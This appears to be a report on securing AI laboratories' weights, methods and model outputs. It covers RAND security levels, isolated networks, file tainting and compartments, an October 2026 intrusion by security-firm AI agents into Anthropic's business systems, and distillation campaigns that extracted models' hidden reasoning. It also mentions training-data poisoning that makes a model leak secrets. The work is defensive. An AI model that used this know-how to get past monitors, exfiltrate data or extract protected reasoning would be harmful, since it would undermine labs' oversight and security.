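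A list of permitted destinations avoids the failure at Equifax, where the inspection device let traffic through once it could no longer read it, because the list needs no decryption certificate. It would not have suited the disputes website, which had to reply to consumers at unpredictable addresses. But a list inside the network could have limited the website to the databases it needed and kept the attackers out of the unrelated ones.

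A laboratory's list of permitted destinations has to name particular accounts or machines rather than whole services. Ding sent Google's files to a personal account on Google's own cloud service, and a rule that permitted the whole service would have let them through. Even then, an attacker may take over a permitted destination and use it as a relay.

Somebody has to maintain the list of allowed destinations, and engineers have to wait when they need a new software package or data source. These requests would be constant on an office network, but a weight server has few legitimate destinations, so its list can be short and seldom change.

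### Encrypted processing in protected hardware

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a server has to decrypt them to run the model. Someone who controls the server can then read them from memory. Confidential computing prevents this with a protected area inside the processor that the operating system and administrators cannot read.

RAND describes how confidential computing should work for weights. A protected area of the hardware generates an encryption key and never releases it. The laboratory encrypts the weights with that key, so a copy taken from storage is useless elsewhere. The hardware runs only code that the laboratory has audited and signed. That code decrypts the weights, computes the model's answer and sends out only that answer.

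Malware with full control of a server could turn off any DLP software on it but still could not read the weights inside the protected area. The laboratory also doesn't have to give a monitoring product access to the weights, so a flaw in that product need not expose them.

RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was an important next step in securing weights. But in mid-2024 RAND considered it immature, and the versions for AI chips did not protect against physical attacks. Confidential computing also makes faults harder to diagnose, because engineers cannot look inside the protected area. The hardware will run a signed program even if it is flawed. A thief may still be able to hide data in the model's answers after they leave the protected area, so inference verification remains useful.

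For SL5, RAND proposes keeping the weights in tamperproof devices that can run and fine-tune a model but have no function for outputting the weights. It based the idea on the hardware that protects the master keys behind website certificates. RAND knew of no existing such device for AI models and left many design questions open, such as how thousands of these devices would work together.

### Isolated networks and the CIA's lost files

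An isolated network has no connection to the outside world, so an intruder on the internet cannot reach it and a program inside cannot upload anything. At SL5, data could leave only rarely, after several people had reviewed it, on storage devices with at most a hundredth of the capacity needed for the weights. The general weakness of DLP at a network gateway is that it has to tell harmful traffic from harmless traffic. Isolation avoids this problem because no traffic leaves the network.

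But people with access to an isolated network can still take data out of it. In 2016 an employee of the US Central Intelligence Agency took a large collection of the agency's hacking tools from an isolated development network, and WikiLeaks began publishing material from it in March 2017 under the name Vault 7. A CIA task force estimated the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes in an October 2017 report, parts of which Senator Ron Wyden released in 2020. The larger figure is 17 times the size of a two-terabyte set of weights. In 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA software engineer, of the theft.

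The task force found that users shared administrators' passwords, that the CIA had not divided most of its sensitive tools into compartments, and that it had no effective controls on removable storage. It also did not monitor what users did on the network, so it learned of the theft from WikiLeaks about a year later. The task force said that if a foreign state had taken the files and not published them, the agency might still not have known.

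The isolation apparently worked, since nobody needed to break in over the internet. It failed to protect the files because the agency relied on it instead of the other controls. A laboratory could make the same mistake, as its staff may become careless with passwords and copies if they believe nobody outside can reach the network. RAND's benchmarks guard against this because each level includes the requirements of the levels below it, so an isolated network at SL5 also needs approvals, logs and disabled USB ports.

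Intruders can still get into isolated systems. RAND cites reports that the attackers behind Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, used front companies to get a mechanic into the plant with a USB device. Getting terabytes out of an isolated site is harder than getting a small program in, but a laboratory has to inspect what enters as well as what leaves.

### RAND's benchmarks and the place of DLP

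RAND's benchmarks list the minimum measures it thought a system would need at each level. The table shows those most directly relevant to copying weights. The last column counts independent security layers, each of which should keep the weights safe even if all the others fail.

| Level | Where the weights are | Who can reach them | Limits on what leaves | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
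| SL1 | Mostly in ordinary cloud data centres, encrypted | Relevant groups of staff, with a log of access | Staff follow rules about keeping data internal | None specified |
| SL2 | Only on servers, with checks for stray copies | Relevant staff, using hardware security keys | No unencrypted weights on public networks | None specified |
| SL3 | A few central locations on dedicated machines | 20 to 100 people, depending on the kind of access | Certified functions, capped output or an isolated network | 2 |
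| SL4 | Physically separate installations | No one or two people can enter without further approval | Hardware caps total output at, for example, 5% of the weights' size per year | 4 |
| SL5 | A fully isolated network or special tamperproof devices | Nobody works on the system alone | At most 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network by any route | 8 |

RAND warns that the benchmarks are not a standard or a compliance test, and some of the numbers are rough. For a one-terabyte model, the SL4 example allows 50 gigabytes a year over the network, while SL5 allows 50 gigabytes a month. SL5 is still stricter overall, because several people must approve everything that leaves the isolated network, but neither number should be treated as a measured safety limit.

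None of the five benchmarks mentions data loss prevention (DLP). RAND's study mentions it only once, in the list of ways to attack weights, where a contractor who handles a company's DLP alerts is an example of an outside supplier with access to sensitive information.

RAND's benchmarks include some DLP functions under other names. The SL2 search for stray copies is much like a DLP scan of data at rest. SL1 includes a firewall that inspects traffic, and SL3 includes automatic alerts for sudden increases in traffic or for large amounts of model output that no human could read. RAND also recommends two outside standards for handling sensitive government information, whose detailed requirements may lead a laboratory to buy DLP software anyway. But the benchmarks emphasize restricting copies, people and connections much more than recognizing stolen data.

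### What the laboratories have published

Anthropic has published the most detail of the three largest American laboratories. Its 2025 report describes two-party control, the limits on outgoing data discussed earlier, and software that lets only approved programs run on employees' computers. Changes to the code around the weights and the security systems need extra review and a cryptographic signature. Anthropic said 5.2% of its employees worked on security or closely related tasks. The report also describes decoys that alert the security team when someone accesses one. RAND lists decoys at SL3, although it notes that many experts consider them ineffective.

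These measures belong to Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which the company narrowed about a week before activating it. Until May 14, 2025, the only insiders the standard explicitly excluded from the threats it covers were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic says that day's revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, and it called the change minor. However, sophisticated insiders are the employees who have or can request access to systems that process weights, and a laboratory has most reason to worry about them. Two-party control should still make theft harder for them.

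The policy changed more fundamentally in February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its original commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it recommends that every frontier developer have security roughly at RAND's SL4 and be able to contain malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive.

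Anthropic therefore now recommends protection against the insiders it excluded in 2025, but does not promise it. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own, because if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies could set the pace. The difference between a recommendation and a promise matters now because Anthropic said in an amended securities filing in November 2026 that it had reached the threshold for accelerated AI research, at which it recommends roughly SL4.

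For that threshold, Anthropic's plan includes ambitious security research and a central log of all critical AI development. AI systems would search the log for suspicious behaviour by people and other AI systems. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company had chosen and started two of the research projects by April 2026.

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes several of the same controls. Access to stored research weights needs approval from more than one person, the storage connects privately to the research environment, and the network blocks traffic to internet destinations that are not on an approved list. Google DeepMind has mostly published security targets rather than descriptions of its controls. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends security in line with SL2 for models that could give serious help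 with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it.

All of this information comes from the companies. Anthropic has offered the clearest signs of outside checking. It holds several security certifications, some of which required audits, and says that outside auditors suggested important improvements to the design of its ASL-3 controls. It also pays outsiders to attack its systems. Certifications show that a company manages security in an orderly way, but not how far a skilled thief would get. The 2025 report does not give the results of the audits or the simulated attacks.

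Anthropic's current policy requires outside review of a risk report when the report covers models past the research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. At least one reviewer with no financial interest in the company must see a nearly complete version and publish comments. This is a stronger check than a certificate. But the policy calls for reviewers with expertise in dangerous AI capabilities. Their task is to judge the report's evidence and reasoning, and they are not required to try to break into the company's systems.

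### The October 2026 intrusion at Anthropic

In October 2026, outsiders broke into part of Anthropic. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Cathedral, a security startup, said its AI agents had entered the company's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. The agents reached salary records and internal messages. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) lists sales, human resources and IT among the systems involved.

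Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. It said the agents had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its bug bounty programme. Cathedral replied that it had followed the standards of security research. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), an automated news summary, Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company closed off the access the same day.

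The two accounts agree on the main facts and differ mostly on how serious the intrusion was. If Anthropic's is right, the intrusion illustrates the benefit of keeping weights separate from ordinary business software. A company can hardly run its sales and payroll without outside suppliers, and each supplier's software gives attackers a possible way in. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, no outside service would have access to the weights, so a flaw in payroll software should not expose them.

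It is weaker evidence that the weights themselves are safe. Only Anthropic could check its logs to see what the agents had reached, and researchers who stop to report a flaw don't show what a thief would have done next. Salary details and private messages could help a spy choose which employees to bribe or deceive, which matters because human approval is one of the controls that protect the weights.

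### Legal duties in California and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company uses cybersecurity practices to prevent anyone inside or outside it from modifying or transferring unreleased weights without authorization. The law does not set a security level. A company can leave out details to protect trade secrets or its own security, but it must describe and justify what it omits. Anthropic handles these duties in documents separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

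SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A laboratory that discovered a quiet theft by a competitor might therefore have no duty to report it under this law.

An Illinois law goes further on verification. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much auditors learn about weight security will depend on what they test. They would learn much more by testing a laboratory's controls with a dummy weight file than by checking only its paperwork. An auditor who checked only Equifax's paperwork might have been satisfied that the company had scanned for the flaw.

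### The cost to research

The main objection to strict isolation is that it slows research. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would most harm productivity, collaboration and culture. At SL4, a change to the code that controls access to the weights would wait at least 24 hours so that several people could examine it. Popular machine-learning software would probably fail the security review because it depends on so many outside packages, so the laboratory would have to secure it or write its own. At SL5, engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a service that had stopped working.

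A laboratory that adopts these restrictions when its competitors don't may fall behind them and lose researchers it needs. If the companies that slow down are the ones that do more careful safety work, strict security could also reduce the amount of that work. Anthropic gives a version of this argument for not committing to its own industry-wide recommendations.

Defenders of isolation reply that most researchers only need to send a model inputs, train it further and measure the results. RAND thinks well-designed functions for these tasks can greatly reduce the conflict between security and productivity. Only those who study the weights directly would have to work in the isolated room. Thiergart and colleagues accept that productivity matters and call for data-centre standards that are "productivity-optimised" for each use. In one small example from practice, Anthropic uses Claude to help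 review routine code changes and says its stricter review process has not significantly slowed its engineers.

The reply is convincing for keeping weights off laptops, blocking unknown destinations and requiring a second approval for each copy. These controls interrupt few people, and a laboratory can adopt them without waiting for its competitors. The reply is less convincing for a fully isolated network, especially for training across several sites, which the draft SL5 standard might make infeasible. No laboratory has published a measurement of how much isolation slows its research, so both sides are relying on judgement. A laboratory could start to measure this by moving one research team into an isolated environment for a few months and comparing its output with that of similar teams outside.

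## Code, methods and model outputs

Isolation suits weights because they are large, can stay on a few servers and rarely have to leave. A laboratory's code and training methods are small, and many employees need them every day. The laboratory also sends its models' outputs to any paying customer. Code, methods and outputs therefore lack most of the advantages that make weights easier to protect than office documents.

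### Secrets with no size defence

In the 2026 RAND study that extended the work on weights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for the methods and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Examples include the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers.

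A custom training pipeline can take tens of thousands of lines of code, but at 40 bytes a line, 50,000 lines take up only 2 megabytes. Under a cap on outbound data that makes stealing a terabyte of weights take a year, 2 megabytes could be stolen in about a minute. Some insights fit in a few sentences, and experts told the RAND team that an idea as important as the one behind the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The team found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend, so a laboratory cannot count on what the team calls a "size defense" for its best ideas.

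Algorithmic improvements are worth stealing because they reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. From 2012 to 2023, they halved it about every eight months. At that pace, a rival that stole two years of improvements it had missed could reach the same performance with an eighth of the computing power it would otherwise need.

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model at once. Using a stolen method still requires chips, data and engineers, so an amateur hacker could do little with it except sell it. A rival developer, however, could apply it to every model they train afterwards. If a rival had learned the core of RLHF before its inventors published it, the rival would have gained no finished model but could have made all its later ones much more usable.

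Outsiders can also infer some insights from the product. Once a company sells a model that reasons at length before answering, its competitors know that this is possible, and no security measure can hide it. Other insights, such as a subtle training trick, leave no visible sign in the product.

### The experts' concern about people

The RAND team held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 with twenty experts, ten in person and ten through written assessments. The team also interviewed eight experts individually. Participants rated which attackers could carry out each kind of attack and how well defenders could prevent it. The team then compared the two ratings to find security levels that were too weak or too strict.

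The group included three specialists in human intelligence (the use of people as sources) but only one AI researcher. Its judgments are therefore probably more reliable on how spies operate than on how much a restriction would slow research. They are also expert opinions rather than counts of thefts.

The study lists 44 kinds of attack. It takes 38 of them from RAND's earlier study of weights and adds six:

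- former employees who take knowledge or files with them
- conversations in which someone draws secrets out of an employee who does not notice
- surveillance from outside a building
- surveillance from inside it
- reading a screen over somebody's shoulder
- poisoned training data that makes a model give away secrets later

The first five can succeed without a file crossing the laboratory's network, which would leave a DLP tool with nothing to inspect.

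The expert participants consistently treated human sources as the most serious threat. AI researchers work in a culture of open discussion, and a researcher at a conference dinner may not know which technical details their employer considers secret. A former employee may not even realize that what they know is proprietary. The participants thought that even amateurs could benefit from former employees' knowledge, exposed passwords and badly configured systems, because these attacks depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. Linwei Ding's theft from Google is only partly an example of this kind of threat, because he uploaded files, and a tool could have stopped the uploads.

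The laboratory's own AI tools can also reveal secrets. A coding assistant with access to all of the laboratory's code may suggest part of a restricted method to an employee who is not allowed to open the original file. A gateway would not detect this, because the method has only moved from one employee's work to another's. Preventing it would require giving the assistant no more access than the person using it has.

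### Ordinary DLP and file tainting

RAND's 2024 benchmarks for weights do not mention DLP, but the 2026 benchmarks include it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker. Each level adds measures to those in the matching level for weights.

ISL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders and the first to include ordinary DLP tools. These tools monitor the channels through which data can leave, and block or quarantine transfers of sensitive material. The laboratory also labels files by sensitivity, restricts where programs can write labelled files, limits copying through the clipboard and screenshots, and bans removable drives and personal devices. These measures cover the file system and the clipboard, the two control points that the Swiss team considered necessary against an insider with only a web browser.

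ISL4 adds a stronger kind of DLP, built into the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel handles programs' requests to read and write files, so it can keep track of where data came from. This is called file tainting, and it works roughly as follows:

1. The laboratory marks a sensitive file, such as a training recipe.
2. When a program reads the file and writes a new one, the kernel puts the same mark on the new file.
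3. When a program tries to write a marked file to an unapproved place, such as a USB drive, the kernel refuses unless someone has granted an exemption, which it logs.

If an engineer copies three lines of the recipe into a new document and compresses it, a hash of the recipe would not match the new file, and a content filter might find nothing suspicious in three lines. Tainting would still mark the new file because it tracks where data came from, not what it looks like, so it avoids much of the weakness of hashes and fingerprints.

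However, marks can spread too far. If an email program has opened one marked attachment, the kernel may not be able to determine which of its later messages contain anything from that attachment. Marking them all will block harmless mail, but the kernel may miss a leak if it marks none. Malware that controls the kernel could also remove the marks.

Human memory is the firmest limit on monitoring. The kernel's records can show that an engineer opened the recipe, but not what the engineer remembers or whom they told.

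One other ISL4 measure can help trace a secret that someone leaks from memory. The laboratory gives different people slightly different versions of the secret, such as a training recipe with one setting changed, and watches for any of these versions to appear outside. If the leaker repeats the altered setting, the laboratory may be able to tell which version leaked. This works only after the leak, and only if the laboratory sees the leaked version. It also means giving honest researchers slightly wrong information, which could spoil an experiment.

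### Dividing knowledge into compartments

Since no tool can control what people remember, the study's main recommendation is to limit what each person learns by dividing secrets into groups and giving each employee access only to the groups they need. With this compartmentalization, a single thief or careless employee can expose only part of what the laboratory knows.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an invented researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data. A colleague's team has developed a secret recipe that makes training much cheaper, and Dr. Chen needs to know how well it works with different data mixtures.

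| Level | What Dr. Chen receives | What an attacker who takes over her side can learn |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | The full recipe, which any employee can open | The full recipe |
| ISL2 | A summary from the other team's leader, after her manager asks | Her own team's material and the summary |
| ISL3 | A cleaned-up summary through a logged channel, which raises an alert the first time the two compartments use it | The same, but requests to many compartments would attract attention |
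| ISL4 | A summary that two people have approved, with a marker unique to her copy | Nothing more about the recipe, even with control of all her compartment's servers |
| ISL5 | A summary carried by hand between isolated buildings | Nothing more about the recipe without a separate operation against the other building or its staff |

The most cost-effective change in the table is probably the one at ISL2. Dr. Chen never needed the full recipe to do her job, and the laboratory can stop giving it to her without buying any software. But this level depends on managers' judgment, and a manager in a hurry may find it easier to send the whole document.

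The higher levels are harder to reconcile with AI research, where people often have to combine ideas from several fields. At ISL5, people in the most sensitive compartments may not work in any other compartment at the same time, so researchers might not notice that two teams' results fit together. RAND lets each laboratory decide where to draw the boundaries. It takes no position on which insights laboratories should keep secret, since publishing some of them may benefit science.

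### The dispute over productivity

The experts largely agreed on the two lowest levels, on the need for compartments and on the importance of insider threats. They disagreed about expensive physical measures, such as soundproof rooms and shielding against radio signals. Most participants from the intelligence world thought these measures were essential for defending against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were necessary or worth the money.

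Disagreement was sharper over measures that interfere with work. ISL4 includes strict rules on foreign travel, mandatory reporting of personal relationships that could create a conflict of interest or a risk of coercion, reviews of publications, and remote work only from approved locations. ISL5 allows no remote work on protected insights and may require staff to live on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting ideas to hurt productivity more than protecting weights does, because it means restricting conversations, documents and daily habits rather than access to one file.

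Experts who wanted strong security and those who emphasized its burdens mostly agreed that it was both needed and burdensome. They disagreed about whether the secrets were worth the burden, which depends partly on how long they stay secret. It would make little sense to move researchers into guarded housing to protect an innovation that others will find within weeks, but a method that competitors are unlikely to discover for years could justify much more protection.

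A laboratory can protect different assets at different security levels. RAND gives the example of a laboratory that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. But secure buildings and staff vetting can take years to set up, so a laboratory may have to start work on them before it knows what it will need to protect.

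### Distillation through ordinary accounts

Distillation is training one model on the answers of another, usually more capable, model. A developer sends the stronger model many prompts, saves its answers and trains the weaker model to produce similar ones. This can give the weaker model some of the stronger one's abilities without copying the stronger one's weights, and for much less than it would cost to develop those abilities independently.

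Distillation is common and often legitimate. Laboratories distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and Greenblatt's proposal for upload limits relied on a weak model trained to imitate a strong one. The dispute concerns companies that distil a competitor's model in breach of the competitor's terms of use.

Most of the controls that protect weights do little to stop a competitor from collecting a model's answers. A tool that inspects outgoing data has no forbidden file to find, because the laboratory chose to send each answer to the account that asked for it. Inference verification would confirm that the answers are genuine but would not stop the competitor from collecting them. A cap on outgoing data has to leave room for customers' answers, which includes the competitor's because the server treats the competitor as a customer.

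The amounts of data are also modest for a large service. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which may not look unusual for a busy customer. If each answer were 1,000 tokens long, at four bytes per token, all 16 million would total 64 gigabytes. A service that sends out a terabyte a day sends that much in about an hour and a half.

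The reasoning that many models write out before they answer does resemble an ordinary secret. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, notes that companies usually hide the full reasoning from users. Competitors want it because it shows how the model reaches an answer as well as what the answer is. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes an operation to extract this hidden reasoning that had begun by early July. The operators obtained the reasoning through their interactions with the model, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or compromising a database.

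### The US agencies' warning

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, published a joint warning about Chinese companies that distil American models on a large scale. The agencies named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. They say these six extracted billions of tokens from American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They call distillation a core part of the companies' development strategy but acknowledge that the technique itself is legitimate.

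The companies gained access through ordinary product routes, such as the laboratories' own APIs, cloud providers and resellers, in breach of the terms of use. A billion tokens of plain text is about 4 gigabytes, so even several billion would take up far less space than a large model's weights.

The agencies also say that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies offer no direct evidence of state direction, so the claim is best treated as an inference.

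It is also unclear how much of the Chinese companies' progress came from distillation. In April, White House official Michael Kratsios said such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million, a figure the agencies call misleading because it leaves out the value of distilled data. But GPT-5, one of the American models that SecureWorld lists as DeepSeek's targets, came out months after the first versions of V3 and of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, so it can have helped only with later versions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit DeepSeek's efficiency at least partly to algorithmic innovations, and count distillation as one of them.

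Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons. If distillation does copy the dangerous abilities, this is a reason for concern even for people who don't mind the commercial loss.

### Countermeasures against distillation

According to Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*, the agencies ask AI companies to take three immediate actions: detect suspicious accounts and prompts, subtly alter the responses that suspected distillers receive, and share information with other companies.

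Providers can detect distillers by monitoring customers' behaviour. SecureWorld reports that the agencies suggest looking for accounts whose use is out of proportion to their subscription, new accounts that go straight to maximum use, and groups of accounts that behave alike. Honest customers, such as large businesses and researchers running benchmarks, can look similar. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 24,000 of which belong to distillers, and its detector catches all of these but also flags 1% of the honest ones. It would flag about 100,000 honest accounts, so about four in five flagged accounts would be honest.

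A false alarm matters more if the provider responds by making its answers worse. Under the agencies' advice, a suspected distiller might get shallower reasoning or a different route to the correct answer, without being told. Telling the account holder would help a real distiller get around the measure, though the agencies say providers should inform safety researchers and outside evaluators. An engineer will complain if a DLP tool wrongly blocks a file transfer, but a customer may never know that an answer was made slightly worse, so the provider loses an easy way to discover its mistakes.

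Sharing information could help because a campaign can spread its requests over several providers, none of which sees all of them. The agencies did not specify who would organize the sharing among competing companies or what legal protection those companies would have.

Laboratories have also tried to stop distillers from extracting hidden reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026) says early evidence suggests that new methods cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports the same result as a 10- to 100-fold drop in reasoning tokens extracted.

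That is a large improvement, and better evidence than most DLP vendors offer. But Anthropic can count only the distillers it detects, so the figures would omit any it missed. A 99% cut would still leave 10 million of every billion tokens. The restriction also covers only reasoning, so a competitor can still train on final answers, which Anthropic has to provide to have a product.

Before Anthropic published these figures, a commentary in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that companies' technical defences had not been enough. It called on the US government to impose trade restrictions and sanctions in stages. Such penalties could discourage a company that wants to do business abroad, but they depend on the government identifying the company responsible.

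### Ranking the artifacts

The table ranks six kinds of artifact by how well the main lessons from DLP apply to them, from best to worst.

| Artifact | Capping outgoing data | Matching registered copies | Keeping few copies and few users | Monitoring for unusual transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | Strong | Catches accidents | Strong | Strong |
| Checkpoints | Strong | Catches accidents | Fair, since researchers use them | Fair, if copying is routine |
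| Datasets | Fair, against bulk theft | Fair for exclusive text | Fair | Fair |
| Code | Weak | Fair for whole files | Weak, since engineers need it | Fair |
| Model outputs | Weak, though limits on each account help | None | Only for hidden reasoning | Fair, with many false suspects |
| Methods | None | Written versions only | Fair, through compartments | Weak |

Checkpoints are as large as finished weights but rank just below them because researchers make and copy more checkpoints. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list old checkpoints among the extra copies that may be less secure than the main one. A laboratory can protect checkpoints nearly as well as finished weights by deleting those it no longer needs and keeping the rest on the same restricted servers.

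Datasets can be large too. The Pile, a public collection of training text from 2020, takes up about 800 gigabytes, and sending it out at 250 kilobits per second would take almost ten months. But a tenth of a dataset is still useful, unlike a fragment of a weight file. Much of the text may also come from public sources. In that case, the valuable secret is how the laboratory selected and cleaned the text, and a description of that method can fit on a page.

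Code ranks lower because it is small and engineers need to read and change it. Fingerprints and file tainting can still catch someone taking whole files, but they help less with a short function that a programmer could rewrite from memory.

The order of the last two is debatable. Outputs are the only artifact that a laboratory deliberately sends to strangers, and it cannot tell from a single answer whether the recipient is a distiller or a customer. But a distiller needs a great many answers, all of which pass through servers that the laboratory or its partners control, so they can count, limit and investigate the requests. Someone can disclose a method in one conversation outside the office. Compartments reduce how many people could have that conversation, but no DLP tool can interrupt it.
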